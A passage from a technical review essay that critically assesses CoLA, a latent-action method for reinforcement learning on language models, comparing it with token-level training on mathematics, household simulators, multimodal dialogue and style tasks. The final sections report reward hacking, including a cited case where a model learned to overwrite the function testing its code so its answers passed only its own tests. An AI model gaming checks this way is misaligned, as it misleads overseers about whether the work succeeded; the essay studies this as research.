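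The bound for single tokens extends to whole replies. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019) proves a version for complete sequences of behaviour, including those where one latent choice lasts for several steps. For CoLA, the change in the distribution of replies is at most the sum of the changes in the policy at each token, averaged over the replies it writes.

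A limit of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 300-token reply. That is enough for a kind of reply that used to appear once in a thousand times to appear about half the time. A limit on drift is therefore a weak guarantee against any particular bad reply unless the limit is very tight.

The penalty can also apply to changes that don't affect the text, such as switching between two actions that lead to identical token probabilities. A given penalty on actions therefore constrains the text at least as much as the same penalty on tokens would, which could help explain differences between the two kinds of training that are unrelated to the quality of the actions. Training without a KL penalty removes this bound, but the policy still cannot leave the convex hull.

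### Are 64 actions easier to explore than 128,000 tokens?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions to find out which ones earn a reward. Jia and colleagues argue that this is difficult with 128,000 possible actions and easier with a small codebook. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* makes the same argument by giving the size of the search space as V^m, where V is the vocabulary size and m is the maximum reply length in tokens. For the Qwen models used in that paper, latent actions cut V from 152,000 to 128.

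The formula describes the search only if the model picks tokens with equal probability, which a trained language model does not do. Llama-3.1-8B has an average loss of 1.77 nats, so its predictions are about as uncertain as an even choice among six tokens (e^1.77 ≈ 5.9), while its vocabulary is more than 20,000 times larger.

This figure is only a rough guide, because the loss on existing text measures how well a model fits that text, not how many continuations the model is likely to produce. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) makes this distinction and measures the second quantity with a *branching factor*, the effective number of next tokens when the model writes its own text. For Llama-3.1-8B answering science and mathematics questions, the branching factor was 1.35, and for the version trained to follow instructions it was 1.31. Both numbers come from sampling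 settings that cut off unlikely tokens. On a story-writing task with looser settings, the branching factor for one family of models fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after training on example replies, then to 2.17 after training on preferences.

The branching factor also tends to fall as a reply gets longer, so the real choices come mostly near the beginning. Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model restart from partway through its own answer. Accuracy dropped when they resampled from the 25th token, and more sharply from the 200th. Exploring equally at every token would waste much of the exploration on positions where little is left to decide.

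*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found the same concentration in a Llama model fine-tuned on conversations. After the first token of a reply, the most probable token held about 60 per cent of the probability, and the top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary held more than 90 per cent.

Ahmadian and colleagues also tested whether the large vocabulary causes trouble in training. If it did, the estimates that guide each update would be very noisy, and reducing the noise should help. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, has a setting that trades noise against bias. Reward was highest when this setting did nothing to reduce noise, and it fell steadily as they turned the noise reduction up. Simpler algorithms then did better than PPO in every combination of model and dataset they tried. One of these, RLOO, is among the algorithms that Jia and colleagues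 recommend for training CoLA's policy, so the evidence for RLOO is also evidence that token-level training works well with a large vocabulary.

It is fairer to compare the effective number of options at each step. If CoLA predicts text about as well as Llama, the policy's minimum loss is 1.32 nats, which is equivalent to an even choice among 3.7 actions. By this measure, moving from tokens to latent actions reduces the options from about six to about four, a factor of at most 1.6, compared with a factor of 2,000 by raw count.

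Reducing the search by a factor of 1.6 at every step still compounds over a long reply, which could favor latent actions. But the remaining 0.45 nats are decisions that the policy does not make, because the world model fixes them by taking its top token. The smaller search is therefore worse when the reward depends on one of those decisions.

An ordinary model can also be limited to 64 options without a codebook, by sampling only from its 64 most probable tokens. Comparing CoLA with token-level training under that restriction would show whether the learned actions contribute anything beyond removing unlikely tokens. The comparison would also help interpret the greater diversity that both research groups measured in text generated with latent actions.

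A better argument for the codebook is that it groups tokens. In the Nile example, suppose a reply containing "the" receives a high reward. Training makes action 2 more probable, which also makes "about" slightly more probable, even though no reply containing "about" has been rewarded. This helps if the tokens in a group tend to be good or bad together, because each reward then gives the policy information about all of them. Otherwise, the policy learns a preference it should not have. In token-level training, a reward for one token also affects others because the same weights affect many tokens, so experiments are needed to measure how much the grouping helps.

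The number of actions matters more directly when a method has to score every option. Jia and colleagues trained a network to estimate the eventual reward of each action, and used its estimates to guide a search through possible replies. The network needs 64 outputs for latent actions but would need 128,000 for tokens, so each output gets more training examples with latent actions.

In the multimodal system, a full training step was 8 per cent slower with latent actions than with token-level training. Updating the policy took 14 per cent less time, but generating the replies took 13 per cent more, because the system has to choose an action before every token. Latent actions therefore save training time only if the policy needs fewer steps.

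### Do the actions add up to Llama?

Jia and colleagues concluded from the KL divergence of 0.09 between CoLA's mixture and Llama's next-token distribution that the actions may break Llama's distribution down into parts. By Pinsker's inequality, which holds for either direction of the divergence, the two could still differ by up to 21 percentage points on average in the probability they give to some group of next tokens. The divergence also adds up over a text. At 0.09 nats per token, it would total 27 nats over 300 tokens, so the two systems could produce different ranges of replies even if they nearly agree at each step.

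A world model that ignored its actions and copied Llama would score a perfect zero on this test, because averaging 64 copies of one distribution gives the same distribution back. The loss could not have dropped from 1.77 to 0.45 if the actions had no effect, which rules this out. Together, the two results indicate that different actions favor different next tokens, and that the untrained policy's mix of actions averages out to roughly Llama's predictions.

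CoLA takes the top token for each action instead of sampling from the mixture, so neither figure describes the text it generates. In the Nile example, the even policy gives a mixture of (0.4, 0.25, 0.35), but CoLA would produce "long" half the time and "the" half the time, or (0.5, 0, 0.5). Even if the mixture matched an ordinary model's distribution exactly, CoLA would never generate "about" here.

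CoLA could match the mixture by sampling each token from the chosen action's distribution. This would bring back Llama's less likely words, along with some of its mistakes, but an action would then only change the odds of the next token rather than determine it. Jia and colleagues chose to take the top token, which gives each action a dependable effect but rules out some text that sampling could produce.

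### A separate place to make the choice

If the policy cannot widen what the model can say, its main advantage is that it puts the choice in a small, separate network. Reward training in CoLA adjusts less than a quarter as many weights as token-level training and leaves the world model unchanged. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* notes the same benefit for simulated bodies, where several tasks can share one lower policy and reuse its learned movements. An operator could similarly keep one language world model and train separate policies for it, perhaps one that writes for six-year-olds and another for hydrologists.

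A separate network can also steer a model with ordinary words instead of latent actions. Yang and colleagues had Llama-3-70B, which had no instruction training, write replies with occasional help from a much smaller instruction-trained model. Whenever the large model's top token had a low probability, the small model wrote one word. Most of these words came early in the reply, and a few were enough to lower the large model's branching factor to a level typical of instruction-trained models. The method used no codebook and did not change the large model's weights.

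A codebook also restricts the choices, which can help or hurt. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of a restriction that helped. A simulated four-legged walker had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. Many policies learned to walk but never discovered the reward for moving the box. Policies learned faster when a penalty kept them close to typical movements, and fastest when those movements included ways of handling the box. The paper adds that narrowing the search helps only if the narrower space contains the solution.

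CoLA's policy can reach only the tokens that its 64 actions favour in each context. Reward training can teach the policy to find good replies made up of those tokens, but a reply that needs a token no action favours requires retraining the world model.

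## Does rewarding the policy work better than rewarding the tokens?

In most published comparisons, a latent-action system trained on rewards scores higher than an ordinary model trained on the same rewards. Rewards might work better on latent actions, or the latent-action system might have already scored higher before reward training began. For CoLA, Jia and colleagues published scores from before and after reward training, which makes it possible to separate the two explanations.

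### Mathematics

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems whose answers a program can check. Jia and colleagues first fine-tuned both systems on NuminaMath, a collection of worked solutions. They fine-tuned Llama in the usual way and CoLA with FTA-P, in which the policy supplies the actions. They then trained both systems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The paper describes this reward training as building on the fine-tuned models, so the first column below should be the starting point for the second.

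| MATH-500 | After fine-tuning | After reward training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, token-level | 36.0 | 38.2 | +2.2 |
| CoLA | 41.0 | 42.4 | +1.4 |

CoLA led Llama by 5.0 points before training with rewards and by 4.2 points afterwards. Llama solved 11 more problems after the training, and CoLA solved 7 more. This difference of four problems means little, because each system has only one score, and a score near 40 per cent on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that rewards work better on latent actions than on tokens.

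CoLA's lead from fine-tuning also appeared on GSM8K, a set of school word problems (78.3 against 75.9), on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition (3.6 against 2.8), and on DROP, a test of reasoning about a passage (52.5 against 48.4). Latent actions might explain this lead, but CoLA also had 2 billion more weights and had trained on 200 billion tokens that included mathematics.

Jia and colleagues checked for this by training Llama further on the same data and, separately, by adding eight layers to it, as many as CoLA's policy has. Both changes slightly lowered Llama's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. But these checks stopped at 5 billion tokens and did not include MATH-500. The choice of fine-tuning recipe also changed CoLA's score by 16 points, to only 25.0 with FTA-I, which is more than ten times as much as the rewards changed it.

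### Searching over latent actions

CoLA's highest score on MATH-500, 68.2, came from adding a search. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of partial solutions, in which each branch adds up to 64 tokens. It repeats four steps, up to 64 times:

1. Starting from the problem, the program follows the most promising branch at each fork until it reaches the end of the tree.
2. It adds a new branch there.
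3. The language model completes the solution from that point, and a reward model with 72 billion weights, made for mathematics, scores it.
4. The program adds the score to the record of every branch on the path.

The most promising branch is the one with the highest value of

Q/N + 0.7 · √(ln M / N)

where Q is the branch's total score so far, N the number of visits to it and M the number of visits to the fork. The left-hand term favours branches that have scored well, and the right-hand term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. At the end, the program outputs the completed solution with the highest score.

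Jia and colleagues' own variant, MCTS-Q, can also branch at a single latent action. Branching at every action would take too long, so the program decides where to branch using a separate network's estimates of each action's eventual reward. If the estimates are good, an action's estimated reward should match that of the best action at the next step. The program treats the squared gap between the two, called the Bellman error, as a measure of uncertainty. It skips ahead by a whole block of actions when the error is below 0.01 and branches otherwise.

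| MATH-500 with search | MCTS | MCTS-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, token-level | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| CoLA | 65.4 | 68.2 |

Search added more than 20 points to both systems, so most of the 68.2 comes from the search and a reward model nine times the size of Llama. Plain MCTS helped Llama slightly more than it helped CoLA and narrowed the gap to 2.2 points. Generating 64 complete solutions independently and keeping the one the reward model scores highest would show how much the tree search itself contributes.

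The change from MCTS to MCTS-Q is better evidence for the codebook. With MCTS-Q, CoLA solved 14 more problems and Llama solved one fewer. This fits the argument that a small codebook helps when a method has to score every option, since CoLA has 64 actions to score and Llama has 128,000 tokens. But the result comes from a single run, and Llama's reward-estimating network was trained with settings chosen for CoLA's network, which may not suit one with so many outputs.

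### "Half the computation"

In the CoLA abstract, Jia and colleagues claim that their method halves computation time on tasks where the model has to think before answering. They base this on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a list of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They gave one reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags and another for a correct answer. Neither system was fine-tuned on the game.

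In one run, CoLA learned the format, meaning where to put the tags, by about step 10 of training, and Llama did so by about step 20. Both then got only 10 to 15 per cent of the training problems right, which Jia and colleagues attribute to Llama's limits. Learning the format sooner does not show that CoLA reaches a given accuracy in half the time, and each step also takes CoLA slightly longer.

### Household tasks and science experiments

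The results favour latent actions more on tasks that take many turns. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, such as finding an object and taking it to another room. ScienceWorld does the same for school science experiments. The model writes a command, the simulator returns the result, and the reward comes only at the end. "Seen" tasks resemble those used for fine-tuning and "unseen" ones do not.

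| | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned | 68.6 | 67.9 | 17.0 | 17.5 |
| Llama, after rewards | 68.6 | 71.6 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| CoLA, fine-tuned | 75.7 | 70.9 | 24.7 | 20.4 |
| CoLA, after rewards | 77.9 | 74.6 | 28.4 | 21.8 |
| Llama's gain from rewards | 0 | +3.7 | +1.0 | −1.9 |
| CoLA's gain from rewards | +2.2 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +1.4 |

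Averaged over the four columns, CoLA led Llama by 5.2 points after fine-tuning and by 7.2 after reward training. Reward training therefore added about 2 points to the lead, roughly three-quarters of which came from ScienceWorld. The ALFWorld percentages match its standard test sets of 140 seen and 134 unseen games. With test sets of that size, reward training gained both models five unseen games, and the only difference was the three seen games that CoLA also gained.

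Jia and colleagues ran reward training on each simulator's validation tasks because the training sets were too large. ALFWorld's standard test games are its validation games, so both systems may have trained on the games later used to test them. If so, the "unseen" scores after reward training are weak evidence of how well either system handles new tasks.

The 71.6 per cent that Llama-3.1-8B scored on ALFWorld with token-level training is also probably well below what that method can achieve. *RLiD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model less than a fifth the size, on token-level rewards and reached 86.6 per cent, although its setup was different, so the scores are not directly comparable.

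### Conversations about images

*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* reports a larger comparison by a separate team at Wuhan University and Alibaba. It covers two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and four reinforcement learning algorithms (GRPO, Dr. GRPO, DAPO and BNPO), all of which compare several replies to the same prompt.

The models trained on two tasks. In one, the model comments on a picture in the voice of a character, such as Rachel Green from the sitcom *Friends*. In the other, it answers a question about a picture in a way that suits the user's circumstances, such as being a mother who works as a cashier. Each task has one test set that resembles the training data and one that does not. The table shows the judge's scores averaged over the four algorithms. A score of 1 again means that the model's replies were as good as the reference replies.

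| Test set | 3B, token | 3B, latent | 7B, token | 7B, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, like training | 0.855 | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Role-play, unlike training | 0.806 | 0.905 | 0.849 | 0.860 |
| Advice, like training | 0.841 | 0.874 | 0.855 | 0.900 |
| Advice, unlike training | 0.836 | 0.837 | 0.839 | 0.851 |

Latent actions gained 0.04 on average, which the researchers report as 4 per cent. The gain was 0.056 for the 3-billion-weight model and 0.024 for the 7-billion-weight model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the larger model's smaller gain is a reason for caution about much larger models.

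When each algorithm is counted separately, latent actions scored higher than token-level training in 29 of 32 comparisons and tied in one. Token-level training scored higher with GRPO on the smaller model for unfamiliar advice (0.845 against 0.837) and with BNPO on the larger model for unfamiliar role-play (0.859 against 0.842). When the two test sets for each task are averaged, latent actions scored higher in all 16 pairs of training runs, which is unlikely to be luck. However, the runs are not fully independent, because all the latent runs at one model size start from the same codebook and policy. The published error margins also reflect repeated evaluation, not repeated training.

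The judge, a language model called Qwen3-235B, also supplied the rewards during training, using the same grading instructions. A higher score therefore shows that the policy learned to satisfy this grader and could do so on new prompts. Earlier research found that grades from these instructions agree well with human judgement, though this agreement can weaken once a model trains on the grades. The role-play scores are a reason to suspect this happened here, because the smaller model scored higher than the larger one after latent-action training, although it had been well behind without any training.

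The improvement was greatest in style. For the smaller model trained with GRPO on familiar characters, the tone score rose from 0.773 with tokens to 0.919 with latent actions, and fluency rose from 0.916 to 0.963. The sample replies are consistent with this: after token-level training, Rachel Green reflects on "countless hours" spent on a tennis court, while the latent-action replies open with "Oh my God", as the character might.

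It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from rewards, because there is no score for the latent-action system between fine-tuning and reward training. In CoLA's experiments, most of the lead was already present before reward training. The token-level runs also improved surprisingly little. On familiar role-play, the smaller model scored 0.838 after GRPO, compared with 0.843 after fine-tuning alone on the full training data. Both kinds of reward training ran for 100 steps at the same learning rate, which may have been too low for one of them because they adjust different networks.

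The researchers checked whether the extra text used to build the codebook could explain the gain. They trained the ordinary models on that text and then fine-tuned them. The average score fell slightly at both model sizes, from 0.817 to 0.814 and from 0.837 to 0.832. On unfamiliar role-play, however, the extra text raised the larger model's score from 0.856 to 0.895, which is higher than any reward-trained version of that model scored, with or without latent actions.

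### Does more variety explain the gains?

Both teams argue that latent actions help because they produce more varied replies. Algorithms like GRPO learn from differences between replies to the same prompt, so a group of identical replies provides no training signal. In one published example, a user asks how to use a ladder safely. Two of the four replies sampled during token-level training are identical, while the four latent-action replies all differ.

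To measure variety, both teams used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Semantic diversity* is the reciprocal of the average similarity between N replies:

D = N(N − 1) / Σᵢ≠ⱼ sim(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the vectors of two replies. Identical replies give D = 1, and an average similarity of 0.8 gives D = 1.25.

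Jia and colleagues gave CoLA and Llama the first 256 tokens of a passage to continue. CoLA's continuations, with actions picked at random, were more diverse than Llama's under ordinary sampling. The test favoured CoLA, because random actions ignore the policy's preferences while Llama sampled from its own probabilities. The multimodal comparison is fairer, because it measures replies sampled during reward training at the same temperature setting.

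| Semantic diversity | Role-play, token | Role-play, latent | Advice, token | Advice, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.079 | 1.248 | 1.042 | 1.191 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.070 | 1.246 | 1.256 | 1.318 |
| DAPO | 1.073 | 1.253 | 1.038 | 1.127 |
| BNPO | 1.077 | 1.291 | 1.257 | 1.315 |

Latent actions gave more diversity in every case. But the measure ignores quality, and replies that go off topic in different ways also have low similarity to each other. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in methods that reward improbable tokens, which can give incoherent text a high novelty score.

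Jia and colleagues partly address this by rating text quality with a separate model, which scored CoLA's output above Llama's. But fluent, varied replies can still be unhelpful, and the diversity score does not distinguish dangerous variations from useful ones. One latent-action reply about the ladder recommends keeping two points of contact while climbing, whereas the reference answer recommends three. The token-level replies also contain mistakes, including advice to place "the top foot in the bottom rung".

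The scores also don't rise consistently with diversity. On the advice task, switching the token-level algorithm from GRPO to BNPO raised diversity from 1.042 to 1.257, a larger increase than latent actions produced for any algorithm. The smaller model's score on familiar advice barely changed, from 0.845 to 0.849, and the larger model's fell from 0.870 to 0.850. Among the latent-action runs, DAPO was the least diverse on this task and had the highest score on familiar advice at both model sizes. Diversity may still help, but a convincing test would raise the temperature of token sampling until its diversity matched that of latent actions, then compare the scores.

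### Rewarding decisions without a codebook

*RLiD* tests a related idea under tighter controls. A program lists the options at each point, such as "go to the fridge", and labels them A, B, C and so on. The model picks a label in one step without writing any text, and rewards adjust the probabilities of the labels. The actions are the listed options instead of learned codes, and each covers a whole decision instead of one token. Chen and colleagues repeated their training runs with different random seeds, and on Countdown they tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

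| Task and model | Accuracy, rewarding decisions | Accuracy, rewarding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ARC science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.6% | 75.9% |
| ARC science questions, Qwen3.5-2B | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.4% | 32.0% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.5% | 16.3% |

In the ARC tests, the token-level models wrote a short explanation before answering. This helped the newer Qwen3.5-2B enough for token-level training to outperform policy-level training, though it used about four times as much compute. In the other two tests, the token-level models in the table wrote only an answer.

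The large leads on Countdown and Sokoban depended on an additional penalty that stopped the model from favouring particular labels. Without it, rewarding decisions did no better than rewarding tokens on Countdown, and the Sokoban score fell to 5.9 per cent. The apparent benefit of a better action space can therefore come largely from a penalty added during training. The same concern applies to the multimodal study, which describes a KL penalty for the latent-action runs but none for the token-level ones.

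Chen and colleagues also prove that rewarding decisions can make learning less noisy. Many sentences can express the same command. If the reward depends only on the command, reinforcing one wording over another adds random variation to the updates without changing their average. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings removes this noise.

For CoLA the same mathematics points the other way. Its world model takes the most probable token, so several actions can lead to one token, and everything that follows depends only on that token. Writing p(x) for the total probability of the actions that produce token x, the update for an action a that produces x splits into two parts:

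∇ log π(a) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log π(a | x)

The last term averages to zero, so it contributes only noise. Suppose actions 8 and 31 both produce "the". Rewarding a good reply that used action 8 makes action 8 more probable at the expense of action 31, although the choice between them made no difference. CoLA could avoid this by rewarding the combined probability of all the actions that lead to the chosen token, but it would have to run the merge module for all 64 actions. The result means that the benefit proved for decisions does not apply to a codebook that picks one token at a time. It does not show that CoLA's updates are noisier than Llama's, because the two systems have different policies.

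### Other work from 2026

The multimodal study comes closest to an independent confirmation of CoLA. It uses the same design with different models and tasks, but does not repeat the tests on Llama. In their survey, Yang and colleagues note that researchers have tested BWArea and CoLA only at moderate sizes, and they list scaling as an open question. They also consider the standard token-level setup sufficient for strong results.

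Several other groups also apply rewards to hidden representations, but their models reason in continuous vectors before writing an answer, so one hidden choice can affect much more than the next token. *LaDi-RL* (2026) generates these vectors with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step. It beat token-level training by 9.4 per cent on writing code and 5.7 per cent on mathematics. In *LEPO*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) add controlled randomness to the vectors so that the model can explore different lines of reasoning. They also report better results than existing methods.

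Such gains are not guaranteed. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) examines Soft-GRPO, an earlier method of this kind that struggled to beat ordinary token-level training. Raising its randomness to encourage wider exploration made training collapse. One cause was that updates could push the hidden vectors in a direction that did not match the reward. Choosing from a fixed list of 64 actions avoids this problem.

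## Does leaving the language model frozen protect its abilities and limit reward hacking?

Training with rewards can raise a model's score while making it worse at other things. Token-level reinforcement learning changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge and grammar, so teaching it to sound more formal might also weaken its arithmetic. In CoLA, rewards change only the policy, and Jia and colleagues argue that the frozen world model should therefore keep its knowledge and fluency.

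Freezing the language model is also expected to limit *reward hacking*, or scoring well on a flawed reward without doing what its designers wanted. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and finds that R1-Zero, which had extra reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more than V3. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that hacking gets worse as the policy drifts from the reward model's training text. CoLA's policy can drift less because its 64 actions limit which tokens it can produce.

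### Four styles, with and without a penalty

Jia and colleagues trained CoLA and Llama-3.1-8B to reply in four styles: academic, business, entertainment and literature. They fine-tuned both systems on example replies, then trained both against the same reward model, once with a KL coefficient β of 0.01 and once with no KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the results.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the system or setting named first.

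| Style | CoLA vs Llama, β = 0.01 | CoLA vs Llama, β = 0 | CoLA, β = 0 vs 0.01 | Llama, β = 0 vs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 50.4 | 99.1 | 61.8 | 0.0 |
| Business | 47.5 | 96.2 | 48.4 | 7.6 |
| Entertainment | 84.1 | 89.7 | 44.7 | 6.4 |
| Literature | 73.9 | 99.5 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
| Average | 64.0 | 96.1 | 52.7 | 3.5 |

Removing the penalty made little difference to CoLA's replies but ruined Llama's, so CoLA's 96.1 per cent win rate mostly reflects how bad Llama's replies became. With the penalty, the two systems were about equal in the academic and business styles. Jia and colleagues give no win rates from before reward training, so CoLA's lead in the other two styles may already have existed then.

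Without the penalty, CoLA answered a request about the longest river in Africa by naming the Nile and giving its length as about 6,650 km, while Llama replied, "As a researcher, I would like to clarify what you mean", and asked for examples. Llama responded the same way when asked to translate a simple French sentence. In the literature style, one of its poems repeated two lines over and over, and another reply broke down into meaningless characters. Its business and entertainment replies usually still answered the question, but each style had a stock opening, such as "Well, that's an easy one!"

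This is good evidence that CoLA was more stable in these runs, but weaker evidence about reward hacking. Jia and colleagues do not report the reward scores. Llama may have learned to produce replies that the reward model scored too highly, or its training may have broken down, which might explain the meaningless characters. CoLA's policy may also have avoided these failures because it changed less. Some of its academic replies read like those of any chatbot, including one that begins "Sure! Here are some tips". A fairer test would compare the two systems' replies at the same reward.

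At β = 0.01, the penalty also did not keep the two systems equally close to their starting points, since it applies to actions in one and tokens in the other. The runs without a penalty avoid this problem.

### Abilities after fine-tuning

Jia and colleagues also checked how well each system kept its general abilities after fine-tuning on the four styles. They used GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test.

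| | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, CoLA | MathQA, Llama | MathQA, CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 49.51 | 48.75 | 39.73 | 34.20 |
| Academic | 40.56 | 52.01 | 38.09 | 34.87 |
| Business | 28.28 | 49.20 | 38.89 | 34.71 |
| Entertainment | 38.29 | 39.20 | 40.13 | 35.11 |
| Literature | 37.60 | 50.49 | 39.50 | 36.18 |
| Average change, as published | −13.58 | −1.03 | −0.58 | +1.02 |

Llama's GSM8K scores fell by an average of 13.33 points, recalculated here because the published average contains a small arithmetic error. By either average, Llama lost far more than CoLA. The exception was the entertainment style, where CoLA fell by 9.55 points and finished less than a point above Llama. On MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, neither system's score changed by more than 0.6 points.

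The MathQA results are less favourable to CoLA. Converting Llama to latent actions lowered the score from 39.73 to 34.20 before any fine-tuning on styles. Fine-tuning then raised CoLA's score by about a point, but Llama still scored higher after each of the four kinds of fine-tuning, by 3.9 points on average.

More importantly, this experiment does not test the effect of freezing the model, because fine-tuning changes the base model's weights in both CoLA and Llama, and the scores were measured before reward training. The CoLA paper's abstract nevertheless attributes the retained abilities to "CoLA with RL".

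Jia and colleagues explain the fine-tuning results differently. They suggest that the latent action already carries information about the next token, so the base model has less to learn. They found that CoLA's weights moved slightly less than Llama's on average (4.99 compared with 5.51). But distance alone explains little, because CoLA's weights moved farther for the literature style (5.57) than Llama's did for the business style (5.39), yet CoLA's GSM8K score rose by 1.74 points while Llama's fell by 21.23.

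*RL's Razor* (2025) finds that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original, measured on the new task, is a better predictor of forgetting. It also finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for similar gains on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise reports more forgetting from supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can still reduce performance, and in *CapTrack* (2026), models trained with GRPO on legal text lost about 4 per cent of their performance on average.

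These findings weaken the case for CoLA's design because fine-tuning usually causes more forgetting than reward training, yet CoLA changes the world model during fine-tuning and freezes it during reward training.

### An earlier test with a frozen decoder

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) tested freezing more directly, before large language models, in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*. They built small dialogue systems in which one network chose a latent action and another, the decoder, turned it into a reply. Rewards changed only the first network. For comparison, they trained ordinary systems in which every word was an action and rewards changed the whole model.

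One of the tasks used MultiWoz, a collection of conversations in which an assistant helps with things like trains and hotels. "Success" means the system provided everything the user asked for. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human replies, so lower is better. BLEU measures how much the system's wording overlaps with human replies, so higher is better.

| MultiWoz | Success | Perplexity | BLEU |
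|---|---|---|---|
| Words as actions, before rewards | 60.96% | 3.98 | 18.9 |
| Words as actions, after rewards | 79.07% | 17.11 | 1.4 |
| Latent actions, before rewards | 57.36% | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Latent actions, after rewards | 79.2% | 5.22 | 12.8 |

Both systems reached the same success rate, so this experiment compares them at equal reward, which the CoLA experiments do not do. The word-level system reached that rate by listing train numbers and places in ungrammatical strings, which the scoring program wrongly counted as successful. The latent-action system's replies stayed much closer to human language.

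The other task was haggling over books, hats and balls with a simulated partner. The word-level system learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball, since the partner would eventually give in. After reward training it used only 5 different replies across all the test scenarios, down from 109. The latent-action system's count rose from 58 to 202, though its reward was slightly lower (7.27 against 7.61).

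The frozen decoder did not prevent all the damage, since the latent-action system's BLEU score on MultiWoz still fell by a third. Each latent action in Zhao and colleagues' system also controlled a whole reply, so the benefit may have come from longer actions as well as from freezing. CoLA's policy chooses a latent action at every token, so it has many more chances to degrade the text.

Another weakness of a frozen network is that it is dependable only on inputs similar to those it trained on. When Zhao and colleagues experimented with continuous latent actions, which can take any value, training was often unstable, and they suspect that the policy chose values the decoder was not trained on. CoLA's codebook avoids unfamiliar actions, but the policy could still pick a familiar action in a context where it rarely occurred during training.

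### How a policy can exploit a frozen model

Freezing the world model's weights preserves its knowledge, but that knowledge appears in replies only if the policy picks suitable actions. If reward training teaches the policy to begin every reply with "As a researcher", the replies may never give the length of the Nile. The operator could recover the old behaviour by restoring the old policy, but someone who had trained Llama in the usual way could also do this by restoring a saved copy of the original weights.

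The policy can also produce a bad reply in which each word is a reasonable choice. Each word in Llama's request for clarification follows naturally from the one before, so CoLA could probably write the same sentence if the reward favoured it. It may also be able to repeat lines, because language models often give high probability to text that has just appeared. Freezing the language model should help more against broken language such as meaningless characters, which few actions are likely to favour, than against fluent but useless replies.

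Reward hacking can occur without any training. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model with fixed weights writes n replies and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose one reply in 1,000 asks for needless clarification, and a faulty reward model scores those replies highest. The program would keep such a reply 1.6 per cent of the time when choosing from 16 replies, and 63 per cent of the time when choosing from 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which selecting too strongly for an imperfect reward inevitably lowers true quality.

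### Would adapters or a stronger penalty work as well?

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a common way to train a model while leaving its original weights frozen. It adds the product of two small matrices to a large weight matrix W:

W′ = W + s · BA

Training changes only A and B, and s is a fixed scale. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the *rank* (the shared dimension of A and B) is 8, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

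*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) used LoRA to train LLaMA 7B with a reward model for human preferences. AI judges preferred its replies to those of an older OpenAI model in 47.5 per cent of comparisons when training included a KL penalty and 48.2 per cent when it did not, so removing the penalty did no harm, as with CoLA.

Sun and colleagues also tested factual accuracy by having the models write biographies. Before reward training, 39.7 per cent of the stated facts were correct, compared with 38.4 per cent after LoRA training without a penalty and 34.5 per cent for a model that another team had trained in full with a penalty. LoRA therefore seems to have protected accuracy, but they lacked the computing power to train the full model without a penalty, so they could not check whether it would have collapsed as Llama did. Even with LoRA, win rates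 dropped once the model had drifted far enough from its starting point.

LoRA also fails to prevent hacking when the reward has an obvious loophole. *Steering RL Training* (2025) used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems, where the model's answers could overwrite the function that tested them. The model learned to do this within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, about 79 per cent of its answers passed only the tests it had written, up from almost none.

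Training fewer weights does not necessarily weaken a reward's effect on a model's behavior. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that, for large models, reward training with updates smaller than a kilobyte can often come close to the results of full fine-tuning. CoLA's policy has about 2 billion weights, which is ample capacity to learn unwanted behavior.

A stronger KL penalty is another alternative. Jia and colleagues tried only values of 0 and 0.01, and 0.01 kept Llama about level with CoLA in two of the four styles. Higher values might have helped in the other two, or might have made it harder for Llama to learn the style.

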